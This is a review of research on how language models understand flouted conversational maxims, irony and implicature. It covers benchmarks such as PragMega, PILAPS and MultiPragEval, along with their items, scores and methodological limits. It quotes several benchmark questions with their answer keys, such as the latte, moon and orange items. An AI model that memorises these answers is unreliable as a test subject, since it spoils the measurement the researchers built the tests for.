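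Kao and Goodman therefore added a second dimension, arousal, which is how strongly the speaker feels. People tend to feel strongly about both terrible and amazing weather, so a speaker who says "terrible" on a beautiful day can still convey truthfully that he feels strongly about it. The pragmatic listener, who can see the sunshine, infers that the weather is amazing. His inference depends on the words as well as his prior beliefs, because with the same priors he takes "The weather is ok" to mean that the weather is neutral.

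To compare the model with people, Kao and Goodman asked 49 participants to judge nine pictures of the weather and say how a person looking at each would feel, and used the answers to set the model's priors. Then 59 participants saw the same pictures, each with a remark by someone looking at that view. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated "The weather is terrible" at 0.90 for irony with one of the sunny pictures and at 0.15 with one of the bad-weather pictures. They also judged what the speaker really thought of the weather, and the model's interpretations closely matched theirs.

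The result shows that a rational speaker can have a reason to say the opposite of what he believes, which Grice had left unexplained. But it explains only part of irony, because the man who calls X a fine friend is mocking X, and the weather model doesn't represent mockery.

The model also needs someone to list the possible meanings in advance. Kao and Goodman supplied five states of the weather and the dimensions of feeling, and the formulas distributed probability among them. The reader of the testimonial has no such list and has to think of "he is no good at philosophy" before he can judge how well it explains the letter. In a multiple-choice test, the person who writes the options has already thought of the possible meanings.

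## How is a flouted maxim turned into a test question?

To turn a flouted maxim into a multiple-choice question, a researcher writes a short story, a remark that openly breaks the maxim, the meaning the speaker intends, and a few meanings the speaker does not intend. Several research groups have tested language models on such questions from PragMega, a battery that cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built to study people. Researchers also use the maxims for a different purpose, to judge how well a model itself talks.

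### Grading replies and testing comprehension

Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, argue that many chatbot faults are breaches of conversational maxims. A padded answer breaks Quantity, an invented fact breaks Quality, and a model that guesses at an unclear request instead of asking what the user wants breaks Relation. They add two maxims. Benevolence forbids rude or harmful replies and any help with harmful requests. Transparency requires speakers to be open about what they know, what they can do and what they are unwilling to discuss.

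To test whether models could apply these standards, they had three open models label 1,000 conversations for breaches, and compared the labels on 50 of them with human labels. The models tended to confuse one standard with another. In one conversation, a user asks which wires to cut to mess with a car's engine, and the assistant explains. The answer is plainly on topic, but Llama 3 70B marked it as off topic because the advice could do harm.

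In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) graded replies on a much larger scale. They collected 376,000 questions from the discussion site Reddit, had three models answer them, and used one of the three to label each reply as following or breaking each maxim. Two people then checked a sample of 150 replies. They accepted 94% and 92% of the model's labels for Quality, which the study defined as sounding genuine and reliable rather than being true, but only 51% and 73% for Relation. Relevance is evidently hard to judge even when nobody is flouting a maxim.

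Graders count every breach of a maxim as a fault, and Pawar and colleagues note that their standard does not directly extend to humour or sarcasm. Graders using it would penalise the tea-party guest who answers an insult with a remark about the weather, although everyone in the room understands him. In a comprehension test, someone else breaks the maxim and the model has to explain why. A model could consistently write brief, truthful and relevant replies and still conclude that the guest is interested in the weather.

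### The latte question

Work on PragMega began about ten years ago, when Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson wanted to know whether understanding indirect language takes one ability or several. Olessia Jouravlev gathered existing tests and created many more, bringing the total to 20 tasks, according to MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*. Hu, Floyd and colleagues tested language models on seven of these tasks in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022). Six cover white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour and whether two sentences form a coherent story. In the seventh, called Maxims, a character flouts one of Grice's maxims and the reader must say why.

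The published example is set in a coffee shop. Leslie saw Jane with a man the night before and asks her who he was. Jane replies only, "The latte is unbelievable here." The reader chooses among four explanations of her reply.

| Option | Type | Why a reader might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| "She does not want to discuss the topic that Leslie has raised." | Correct | It explains why Jane changed the subject |
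| "She thinks that it is the best latte in the town." | Literal | It takes Jane's remark at face value |
| "The man who Leslie saw makes unbelievable lattes." | Associative distractor | It joins words from Leslie's question to words from Jane's reply |
| "A coffee break is not a good time to discuss men." | Non-literal distractor | It recognises that Jane is avoiding the question, but gives a reason that the story does not support |

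Grice's reasoning leads fairly directly to the correct option. Jane was with the man, so she presumably knows who he is, and nothing suggests that she misheard. Her remark is irrelevant to the question, and she must expect Leslie to notice. The obvious explanation is that she would rather not talk about him.

However, some of the wrong options are more plausible than others. If the man worked behind the counter, Jane's remark would be a playful but relevant answer to the question of who he was. Jane is therefore still cooperative under the associative distractor, as Grice's pattern requires, and a reader has to reject it because it is far-fetched. Davis raised the same problem about the testimonial, where the maxims alone did not rule out the brilliant philosopher who steals. The non-literal distractor is also close to the right answer, since someone who thinks a coffee break is the wrong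 time to discuss men doesn't want to discuss this one now. Even the literal option may be true, since Jane can enjoy her coffee while dodging a question. Its only fault is that it doesn't explain why she said so at that moment. Hu and colleagues accept that their answers are "correct" only by a norm, and that people vary widely in how they use and understand non-literal language.

The wording of the question also affects what is being tested. In the irony task, a father whose children are fighting in the back of the car says "Oh, it is so pleasant here", and the reader has to say what he wanted to convey. In the Maxims task, the reader has to say why Jane responded as she did, which is a question about her motive. For Jane to *mean* that she doesn't want to discuss the man, on Grice's account, she must want Leslie to recognise this. If she just hopes that mentioning the coffee will distract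 Leslie, she is evading the question and has implicated nothing, but the same option is still correct.

The white-lies task has the same form of question. Henry has been watching television, switches it off and picks up a textbook. When his mother asks what he has been doing, he says "Reading." This is a violation in Grice's sense, because Henry needs his mother not to notice that he is deceiving her. Readers who explain his answer have understood his motive, but he had no further meaning to recover. A correct answer about Jane could come from the same kind of understanding.

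A model's score on PragMega's Maxims task covers only some kinds of flouting, despite the task's name. Irony and metaphor flout the maxim of Quality on Grice's account, but PragMega tests them separately.

### From four options to a score

Hu and colleagues gave the models almost the same instructions as the human participants. The main difference was that people were told to answer as quickly as possible, while the models got a line listing the permitted answers. The prompt contained the story, the question and the numbered options, and ended with the word "Answer:". The researchers compared the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" as the next token and took the most probable number as the model's choice. The models wrote nothing, so they could not reason in words first.

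A model might favour "1" whatever the question. To control for this, Hu and colleagues made five versions of every item, each with the options in a random order. A model that always picks "1" is then right only when the correct option comes first, which over many items is about a quarter of the time, the same as guessing.

The test has few stories, and shuffling doesn't create new ones. Hu and colleagues give a range of 20 to 40 items per task. In a follow-up experiment, their participants answered 105 questions from five of the tasks, which suggests about 20 for Maxims. With 20 items, each is worth five percentage points, and a model that gets half of them right has a 95% margin of error of roughly 22 points. Hu and colleagues don't consider this a major concern, because experts validated the items, people had answered the same ones, and the results were clear enough to tell the models apart.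 Their argument is reasonable for comparing a model that guesses with one that comes close to human performance, but it would not justify ranking two models that differ by a few points.

### Seven models from 2022 and earlier

The models are now obsolete, but much of the later argument followed the study's approach. The table lists the models by number of parameters, the values set during training. For comparison, Hu and colleagues had answers from 374 people.

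| Model | Parameters | Result across the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | At chance |
| Flan-T5 (base) | 250 million | Accuracy at chance, with a preference for literal options |
| InstructGPT-3 (ada) | About 350 million | At chance |
| Tk-Instruct (3B) | 3 billion | Preferred literal options |
| Flan-T5 (XL) | 3 billion | Above chance on every task |
| Tk-Instruct (11B) | 11 billion | Above chance on every task except Maxims |
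| text-davinci-002 | Not public | Above chance on every task, with answers distributed most like people's |

Accuracy rose sharply above one billion parameters. Size did not fully explain accuracy, since Flan-T5 (XL) did better than the Tk-Instruct model of the same size. Developers had trained each model on a different collection of well over a thousand tasks with instructions.

The models did worst on humour, irony and Maxims. In the humour task, text-davinci-002 picked the funniest ending for a joke only 55% of the time. Hu and colleagues point out that in all three tasks someone upsets an expectation. The punchline doesn't fit the story, the ironist says the opposite of what he believes, and the person who flouts a maxim disregards a rule of conversation. They suggest that the models may not have represented the social expectations that human listeners have. The tasks also differ in many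 other ways, including how far-fetched the wrong options are, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

The labelled options also make it possible to analyse the mistakes. People mostly chose the correct option, sometimes the literal one, and rarely a distractor. Text-davinci-002 followed the same order but chose the literal option more often. Its errors therefore did not come from failing to understand the sentences, because a model that could not process "The latte is unbelievable here" would have no reason to choose the literal option over a distractor that also mentions lattes. One exception was that when text-davinci-002 missed the right punchline, it was much more likely to choose another funny ending than a neutral one.

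### Removing and scrambling the story

A model could do well on these questions without using the story if the remark and the options gave the answer away. To check, Hu and colleagues removed the stories and kept only the remark, the question and the options. In one story, Dan has broken his mother's vase. The shortened item begins with Dan saying "The dog knocked it over", then asks why he responded that way. Thirty new participants and the three best models answered the shortened items.

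Both people and models lost the most accuracy on irony, followed by white lies and Maxims. They lost less on indirect requests and metaphor, which makes sense because "I am getting cold" suggests a request almost anywhere, and calling investors "squirrels collecting nuts" usually means they are saving for the future. "It is so pleasant here" could be sincere or ironic, and the reader can tell which only from the quarrelling children in the story. Jane's remark about the latte also depends on context, because without Leslie's question it breaks no maxim and the reader has no reason to look for another meaning.

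The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the models used the stories, but it doesn't show how they used them. In a second manipulation, Hu and colleagues shuffled the sentences in each story, and in another version all its words, including those of the remark itself. They left the question and the options intact. The three models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with the notable exception of metaphor.

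After scrambling, a reader cannot directly see who asked what and who answered, and Grice's reasoning depends on that information. The result suggests that the models could often choose correctly from the story's words and the well-formed answer options. It does not prove this, because a reader good at anagrams could reconstruct much of a three-sentence story from its words, and the options give hints. Hu and colleagues expected scrambling to disrupt people more than the models, but they did not test people on the scrambled items.

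Hu and colleagues also tested whether the same items were hard for models and people. For each task and model, they correlated the share of people who answered an item correctly with the probability the model assigned to the correct option. The correlations were generally higher for the larger models, and strongest for indirect requests, irony, Maxims and metaphor. The researchers infer that models and people respond to similar cues, such as an explicit statement that a character becomes angry. But flawed items would produce the same correlation. In the latte item, for example, the correct option and the non-literal distractor are nearly as good as each other. People and models will both divide between such options, even if they choose in different ways.

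### Noticing the breach and finding the intention

Before running the tests, Hu and colleagues considered what a model might learn about each task from text alone. Writers seldom explain an indirect request, but in a story, one character may say "It's cold in here" and another may then close the window. A model could learn to connect the remark with the action. Irony often comes with a description of how the characters feel, or with cheerful words in a gloomy passage.

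For Maxims, they conjectured more specifically that a model may easily recognise *that* a speaker is flouting a maxim, because the remark is unusually long, has a rare grammatical construction or departs in meaning from what came before. It is less clear that the model can recover *why* the speaker did it. These signs would fit Quantity, Manner and Relation, but would be less useful for Quality, since a false sentence can look exactly like a true one.

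The models' mistakes provide a rough check on this idea. If a model detected something odd about Jane's reply but could not find her reason, it should avoid the literal option and guess among the other three. Across the tasks, however, the better models' errors were mostly literal. Either these models often failed to detect the breach, or they detected it but it did not affect their choice. The multiple-choice format cannot separate these possibilities, because no question in the Maxims task asks whether the reply is odd.

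One of two explanations Hu and colleagues offer for the models' successes is that the models may have nothing like a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others, and may choose answers from low-level cues in the language. They cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which models did poorly on questions about false beliefs, or failed when researchers made trivial changes to well-known ones. If this explanation is right, people might also understand some indirect language from the statistics of language, without representing anyone's mind.

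Alternatively, the models may have acquired a rough theory of mind as a by-product of learning to predict text. People's words depend on what they believe and want, so a system that tracked beliefs and wishes would predict the words better. Hu and colleagues cite Jacob Andreas, who argued in 2022 that language models infer approximate representations of the mental states behind a text. Even if a model has this ability, it might not need it to answer the latte question. Hu and colleagues say their experiments cannot decide between the explanations, and the items were not designed specifically to require a theory of mind.

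Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, including Hu, later tested this question more directly in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026). They gave 48 open models 22 sets of questions on theory of mind and 16 on indirect language, including the PragMega items. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68). A model's score on theory of mind also predicted its score on indirect language better than two tests of general language ability did.

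A correlation could still arise because some models are better at everything, so the researchers also compared activity inside 20 of the models on two kinds of short story. In the first kind, the reader has to think about what a character believes. For example, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the question is where Tom will look. In the second kind, something is out of date but nobody's belief matters, as with an old printed bus timetable. The researchers picked out the units, at most 1% of the total, whose activity differed most between the two kinds, and set them to zero.

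When Tsvilodub and colleagues switched off the units that distinguished the stories, accuracy on theory of mind and on indirect language fell further than when they switched off an equal number of units that did not. They found no credible fall on the tests of general language ability. These results favour the idea that models use some of the same machinery to reason about minds and to interpret indirect remarks, though Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The fall on indirect language was not credibly larger than the change on general language. Switching off the units also damaged the models' ability to keep track of objects and their changing states, so the shared machinery may not be specific to minds. The biggest difficulty is that units located with stories about communicative intentions, such as irony and deceit, did not show the predicted effect. Some of the test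 questions had also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

### What the tasks measure in people

A task's name doesn't show which ability it measures, even in people. The MIT team built the battery for a study that addresses this by examining how people's scores on different tasks correlate. If people who are good at irony also tend to be good at indirect requests, beyond what their general ability would predict, the two tasks probably draw on something in common. Tasks whose scores are only weakly related, as irony and tone of voice might be, probably draw on different abilities.

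Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, under the title *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*. In their first experiment, 376 people each spent about eight hours on the 20 tasks. A factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying abilities that could account for the correlations among many scores, found three clusters after the researchers had controlled for general cognitive ability. The clusters correspond to:

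- understanding social conventions;
- interpreting intonation, as when someone who says "I wanted blue and *black* socks" implies that the black ones were forgotten; and
- working out causes from knowledge of the world.

The clusters largely reappeared in a preregistered second experiment with 400 new people. An earlier version of the paper, *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, reports that this experiment also ruled out the possibility that the intonation tasks clustered together only because people had to listen to them.

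The Maxims task almost certainly belongs with social conventions. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Interprets Sarcasm, Tone, and Hidden Meaning*, lists conversational implicatures, irony and indirect requests among the phenomena for which social conventions are critical. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) also put PragMega's implicature questions in this group when they used them to screen participants.

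The grouping fits the models' results only in part. Irony and Maxims were both among the weakest tasks for the seven early models, as one might expect if models lacked an ability that both tasks require. But indirect requests require the same ability in people, and the models did better on them. Models learn from different experience than people do, so their abilities need not group in the same way. A model's training data may include thousands of stories in which someone shuts a window after a remark about the cold, and far fewer that explain why someone praised the coffee.

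The screening by Chi and colleagues also gives reason for caution about the human scores used for comparison. Participants had to answer at least five of six questions correctly in each of three groups (implicatures, requests and coherence) and finish all 18 within seven minutes. Only 676 of 1,196 people passed. Some of the rest may have been slow or inattentive, since nobody had told them that it was a test. Still, the battery's items were chosen so that people would differ on them, so a model that matches the human average has matched a score that reflects many mistaken answers. For half of their implicature and request questions, Chi and colleagues also made the literal answer the correct one. Anyone who has simply learned to avoid literal answers would get these questions wrong, although that habit would raise their score on the original Maxims task.

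Researchers named the three clusters after seeing which tasks fell into them, and the name "social conventions" does not explain how people choose their answers. Nautilus' *The 3 Ways We Read Between the Lines* (2025) reports the researchers' view that understanding social conventions requires reasoning about other people's mental states. The factor analysis cannot establish this, because it measures only which scores rise and fall together. A reader could work out from Jane's situation that she wants Leslie to drop the subject, or could choose the same option without thinking about Jane in particular, just by knowing that people often change the subject when a question is unwelcome.

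## How well do models score, and does it hold in longer dialogue?

A question with only two possible answers, yes and no, is easier than the one about Jane's latte. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used this format for an early large comparison of language models, and later researchers have rerun its questions on newer models.

### Yes or no

Ruis and colleagues took 600 short exchanges from a collection by George and Mamidi. In each, someone asks a yes-or-no question and gets an indirect reply. In one exchange, almost the same as Alan and Barb's, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party, and he answers "I have to work." The researchers completed each exchange once with "which means yes" and once with "which means no". A model was right if it gave the correct version a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They repeated this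 with six different wordings. They could not get probabilities from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so they had these two models write "yes" or "no" instead.

Juan's reply, like Barb's, breaks no maxim. Other replies in the collection flout one, such as "Is the Pope Catholic?" in answer to "Are you having fun?" The test therefore measures how well models understand implicatures in general, including some that arise from flouting a maxim.

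Twenty people answered the questions and scored 86.2% on average. The table gives some of the models' scores, first without examples and then with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Training after next-token prediction | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere (52 billion) | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot (2.7 billion) | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
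| Flan-T5 (11 billion) | Many tasks, one instruction for each whole task | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command (52 billion) | Many tasks, a new instruction for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-001 (size not public) | As Cohere-command | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4 (size not public) | As Cohere-command | 81.8% | 82.0% |

The kind of fine-tuning mattered more than size. With five examples, Cohere-command beat base models more than three times as large. It also beat the Cohere base model, which differs only in lacking instruction tuning, by ten points. Scores still rose with size in OpenAI's 001 series, from 56.5% for the smallest model to 72.3% for the largest.

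Without examples, the two Cohere models scored almost the same. Ruis and colleagues suspected that Cohere-command could understand the replies but needed examples of the answer format. They gave it examples with randomly assigned answers, and it did just as well as with correct ones. The examples must therefore have taught it the answer format rather than how to interpret a reply.

The researchers could not prove that the style of instruction tuning caused the difference, because the companies had not published how they trained their models. The Cohere pair comes closest to a controlled comparison, but only one of its two models is instruction-tuned, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of style.

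GPT-4 scored 86.5%, level with the human average, when its five examples included written reasoning. Models persistently misread one exchange, in which "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" is answered by "You can't rely on it." The reply means yes, there is a bus. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six prompt wordings until it wrote out its reasoning, and then got it right with five. Written reasoning lowered text-davinci-001's score from 74.5% to 67.3%.

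Ruis and colleagues also sorted some of the questions by hand into 47 generalised implicatures, such as "some" implying "not all", and 94 particularised ones. GPT-4's lead over Cohere-command came mostly from the generalised questions, and the two did about equally well on the particularised ones. Flouting a maxim produces particularised implicatures, so GPT-4's lead in total score is less impressive for this topic.

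A yes-or-no answer can also leave out much of what the speaker meant. In an example from Ruis and colleagues, Esther asks to borrow a stapler and Juan says, "Here's the key to my office." He means yes, and also that the stapler is in his office and the office is locked. A model that infers only the "yes" would still be scored as correct.

### When in training the ability appears

Developers have since released open models with saved copies from each stage of training, which allow better comparisons. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* repeated the yes-or-no test on newer base models, without examples. OLMo-2, with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.5%, while GPT-3 had scored 57.7% with more than five times as many parameters. Training a model to predict text can therefore bring it well above chance on this test without instruction tuning. The newer models probably did better because they learned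 from more and better text.

The same study used a harder task, in which a model has to explain what a speaker intends by each of two possible replies and why somemight prefer it to the other. In one example, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other might answer, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" GPT-4.1 marks the model's explanation out of ten against a reference explanation that GPT-4o wrote and three of the researchers approved. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged around 6. Scores generally rose after instruction tuning and again after preference alignment, to 8 or more.

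Preference alignment after instruction tuning doesn't seem to improve scores on the yes-or-no test. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the test to several models at different stages of training, with four examples in the prompt. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 69.8% as a base model, 73.3% after instruction tuning and 70.5% after preference alignment. OLMo-3, a later model, scored 67.0%, 76.8% and 75.1% at the same stages. But when GPT-4.1 compared explanations that the same OLMo-2 model wrote before and after preference alignment, it chose the one written after alignment 80% of the time.

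GPT-4.1 may have given higher marks to clearer or fuller writing, which could explain part of the gain from preference alignment. The researchers found good agreement between GPT-4.1's marks and human ratings, but people may favor the same qualities in an explanation. Another possibility is that models do learn something about speakers' intentions at this stage that a yes-or-no choice is too crude to detect.

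*Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a preliminary test from 2025, reports that newer models may even be getting worse. It adapts a method for separating what a sentence says from what it implies. Someone who knows that all athletes smoke could call "Some athletes smoke" true on a literal reading, or false because it implies that not all do. Asking for a literal reading should therefore reduce the share of "false" answers. That share fell by about 7 percentage points for people, 3 for GPT-3.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o, 1 for Claude Opus 4 and not at all for GPT-4.1. The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 was the most competent of these models.

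This conclusion is hard to accept because the differences between models are tiny, and GPT-4.1 did far better than the others in a second experiment, where its "false" answers rose by 24.6% when the implicature mattered to the conversation. The study also contradicts itself. It reports that GPT-4o showed no sensitivity to context in that experiment, then explains away GPT-4o's success in it. The test does suggest that a newer model isn't necessarily better at every kind of implicature.

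### From written stories to television dialogue

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, compared models on short stories written as test questions and on dialogue from television comedies. Their test has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Each language has three sets:

- 165 constructed items from PragMega, covering the same seven tasks that Hu and colleagues used, including Maxims;
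- 60 items from television dialogue, with 20 each for humour, irony and maxims; and
- 718 yes-or-no items from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used.

Literal translation can ruin a joke or an idiom, so Cao and colleagues adapted the constructed items for Chinese readers. Three language models each drafted a version, and annotators chose the best draft and revised it. The television items needed no translation because the English ones come from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese ones from *My Own Swordsman*. The researchers shortened the background to each scene and changed the characters' names so that models would be less likely to recognise the episode, but otherwise left the dialogue unchanged. They also wrote the answer options, except for the correct ending in each humour item, which is the script's punchline.

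In one constructed Maxims item, Lenny asks his date Bianka where she lives, and she replies, "I live on the moon." The correct option is that she does not want him to know her address. Her answer is absurd, so a reader can tell at once that she means something else. In a television item, Mark tells Tom that he is ready to go home. Tom objects that he just got there, and Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing." The correct option is that Tom can take him home straight away, and the literal option is that Mark is pleased about the coincidence. Mark's reply is an ordinary remark that is odd only because it treats Tom's objection as good news. As with Jane's latte, the literal option may well be true too.

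Cao and colleagues tested eight models and asked every item in three wordings. On the Maxims items, the average scores were:

| | English, constructed | English, television | Chinese, constructed | Chinese, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98.3% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.0% | 65.0% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 51.7% | 75.0% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 23.3% |
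| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.3% | 40.0% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.3% | 45.0% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Average of the eight models | 68.3% | 52.7% | 58.3% | 49.0% |
| Native speakers | Not tested | 79.0% | Not tested | 91.0% |

The averages depend heavily on which models were tested, and half of these have eight billion parameters or fewer. The best model does nearly as well as native speakers in Chinese and somewhat better in English, while some of the others score close to chance.

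Gemini-3.5-Flash also did better than native speakers on television humour and irony in both languages. People found humour the hardest, getting 66% correct in English, against 78% for Gemini. Having read the script during training could also help a model most on humour, because the correct option repeats the script word for word.

Scores also varied with the models' country of origin. The American models, Gemini and Llama, averaged 66.1% across all the English tasks and 56.3% across the Chinese ones, while the Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, averaged 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese. One likely reason is that only about 8% of Llama 3's training data was in languages other than English. But Cao and colleagues compared only four families of models, which differ in many other ways.

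### What the drop means

When Cao and colleagues averaged scores across humour, irony and maxims, every model did worse on television dialogue than on constructed items in both languages. Overall, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high for television dialogue. This is fairly strong evidence that a good score on constructed items does not guarantee an equally good score on other material.

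The evidence about any one model's performance on maxims is much weaker, because each score again rests on only 20 items. Gemini's drop in English, from 98.3% to 86.7%, amounts to a little over two items. Its television score has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, so Gemini could be somewhat better or worse than native speakers. The human figures come from only ten people per language, all students at the University of Cambridge, and Cao and colleagues use them only for description.

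The cause of the drop is also uncertain. Cao and colleagues suggest that models have trouble combining information from several turns and picking up on implicit social cues. But other differences between the two sets could also explain it. Different people wrote the answer options, and those for the television items may be harder to tell apart. Models may also have been trained on PragMega's questions, which would inflate the constructed scores. The people who took the television items did not take the constructed ones, so we don't know how much their scores would have dropped. In English they missed about a fifth of the television Maxims items, which suggests that some are difficult or ambiguous for people too.

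The television items aren't long conversations either. The exchange between Mark and Tom is three lines, and the researchers condensed the background into a short scenario. A model that does well on such items might still miss an allusion to something a speaker mentioned fifty turns earlier.

Cao and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it as low as possible, to keep it from affecting their comparison of prompts. People who use these models normally may get better answers. Kou and colleagues tested the effect of built-in reasoning on the yes-or-no items by comparing each model with more and less of it. GPT-5 gained 6.2 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.5 and Qwen3-8B gained 6.5, all within the margin of error. Qwen3-8B gained a clearer 17.5 points on a different collection of indirect answers. The same extra reasoning made Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 less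 likely to take "some" to mean "not all". Built-in reasoning would probably have raised some of the television scores, but the size of the gain is unknown.

On the yes-or-no items, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 85.8% in English, almost the same as people in the older study and GPT-4 with written reasoning. This may be close to the highest score the items allow, since Ruis and colleagues deliberately kept ambiguous exchanges and found that some human "errors" were mistakes in the answer key. It is harder to explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 65.8%, less than text-davinci-001 several years earlier, and why the smallest Qwen model beat the largest. The format may account for part of this, since the older study compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", while Cao and colleagues had models reply with the number of an option.

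### Literal mistakes and other mistakes

Cao and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into four types. A literal error is a literal reading of the remark, such as that Bianka is an alien. A wrong-pragmatic error is an incorrect non-literal reading, such as that Bianka is uneducated. An associative error relates to something in the scene but doesn't explain the remark, and a non-sequitur is unrelated to what the speaker wanted to convey.

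Literal errors were the most common, making up 79% of the models' mistakes on constructed items in English and 66% in Chinese. On television dialogue, the shares were lower, at 52% in English and 47% in Chinese.

Literal errors made up a smaller share of people's mistakes than of the models'. The difference was slight for English Maxims items, at 60% for people and 65% for models. For Chinese Maxims items, the shares were 17% and 36%, but the Chinese speakers made only 18 mistakes on these items, three of them literal. The model figures also pool all eight models, so they mostly reflect the weaker ones. On the constructed English items, Llama-3.2-3B made 158 mistakes and Gemini-3.5-Flash made only six.

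Cao and colleagues think models are drawn to literal options because these resemble the remark itself, which would mean the models are responding to a surface feature. A reader who saw nothing odd in the remark would probably choose the literal options too.

The researchers also tested whether models did better when prompted to write notes on each item before answering. With one kind of prompt, the models reasoned step by step. With the other, which the researchers call theory-of-mind prompting, they wrote about the speaker's thoughts, feelings or intentions. Neither helped every model, and Gemini did slightly worse with both. Step-by-step reasoning helped most on the yes-or-no items, by 5.7 percentage points in English and 3.4 in Chinese. Theory-of-mind prompting helped most on television dialogue, by 3.3 points in English and 5.9 in Chinese, though the researchers could not show that these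 gains were reliably larger than those on the other sets.

Step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the share of errors that were literal readings, while theory-of-mind prompts lowered it. On constructed English items, theory-of-mind prompts lowered the share from 79% to 73% and raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%. Multiplying the shares by the error rates gives a rough estimate that literal errors fell from about 21% of all answers to 17%, while other errors rose from 5.6% to 6.4%. Most of the avoided literal errors therefore became correct answers, but some became different mistakes. The same happened in Chinese. On television dialogue, by the same estimate, both kinds of error became less common.

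The most successful theory-of-mind prompt asked what the speaker thinks or intends "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". This directs attention to the speaker, but it also suggests that the literal option is wrong, which it always is in these Maxims items. A model can therefore learn from the prompt to reject the literal option and still not find what the speaker meant.

### Results from stronger models

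Cao and colleagues tested no GPT or Claude model. The closest results for GPT-5 are in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025), which adapted two existing tests into Slovene. GPT-5 averaged 99% on PragMega's irony, metaphor and humour tasks, but the researchers did not include the Maxims task. The other test mixes remarks that flout a maxim with remarks meant literally. GPT-5 scored 81% or 82% on it, depending on the prompt's language, and people scored 85%. Brglez and Vintar warn that the original questions may have been in GPT-5's training data, and that it may have relied on its knowledge of English, since many of the adapted items stay close to their sources.

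Strong models did much worse on a test that makes it harder to rely on the wording. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, put the same question into several different situations. "Don't you feel cold?" is a request to close the window when a timid guest says it to a host who is sitting beside an open one. In another situation it could be an offer to turn on the heater. Each wrong option is a reasonable reading of the same question in some other situation, so a model cannot find the right one from the question alone. On 400 hard items, GPT-5 scored 62%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, against a human average of 88%. (The paper's introduction instead gives GPT-4o the best score, at 76%, which does not match its table of results.)

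The way Arai and Ren chose items exaggerates this gap. They kept an item only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the answer, which nearly guarantees a high human average. They then selected hard items partly because models had disagreed with the annotators. The result shows that these models often go wrong in some situations where people agree, but not how common those situations are.

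Many of the models' mistakes come from reading too much into a remark rather than taking it literally. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the insulting interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself". Arai and Ren found that models frequently preferred interpretations that were too strong or that the situation did not support. A model with this tendency could do very well on Maxims items, because they always contain a hidden meaning.

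GPT-6, the Claude 5 series and Gemini 4 appear to have no published scores on PILAPS, PragMega's Maxims task or the yes-or-no items. Gemini-3.5-Flash already scored nearly perfectly on the constructed English Maxims items, so those leave little room to measure improvement in a stronger model. The television items leave more room, but only 20 in each language test maxims, which is too few to detect a small improvement reliably.

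## Are some maxims harder for models than others?

A single score for all Maxims items, like the one in PILAPS, could hide differences in how well a model handles each maxim. A model might understand what an evasive reply implies but miss the point of an oddly wordy one. Some researchers have therefore sorted their questions by maxim and scored each group separately. Separate scores are useful only if they measure different things and people can agree on which maxim a remark breaks.

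### Sixty questions for each maxim

*MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on 1,200 questions, 300 each in English, German, Korean and Chinese. Each language has 60 questions per maxim and another 60 in which the speaker intends only the literal meaning of the words. The researchers wrote the questions in Korean and translated them by machine. Linguists then corrected the translations and adapted names and settings to each language.

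In one Relation question, Emily sees a large pile of oranges in Charlie's kitchen and asks why there are so many. Charlie answers, "My uncle lives in Florida." The correct option is that his uncle sent them, and the literal option is that his uncle resides in Florida. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%. The last option is always "None of the above", which is sometimes correct.

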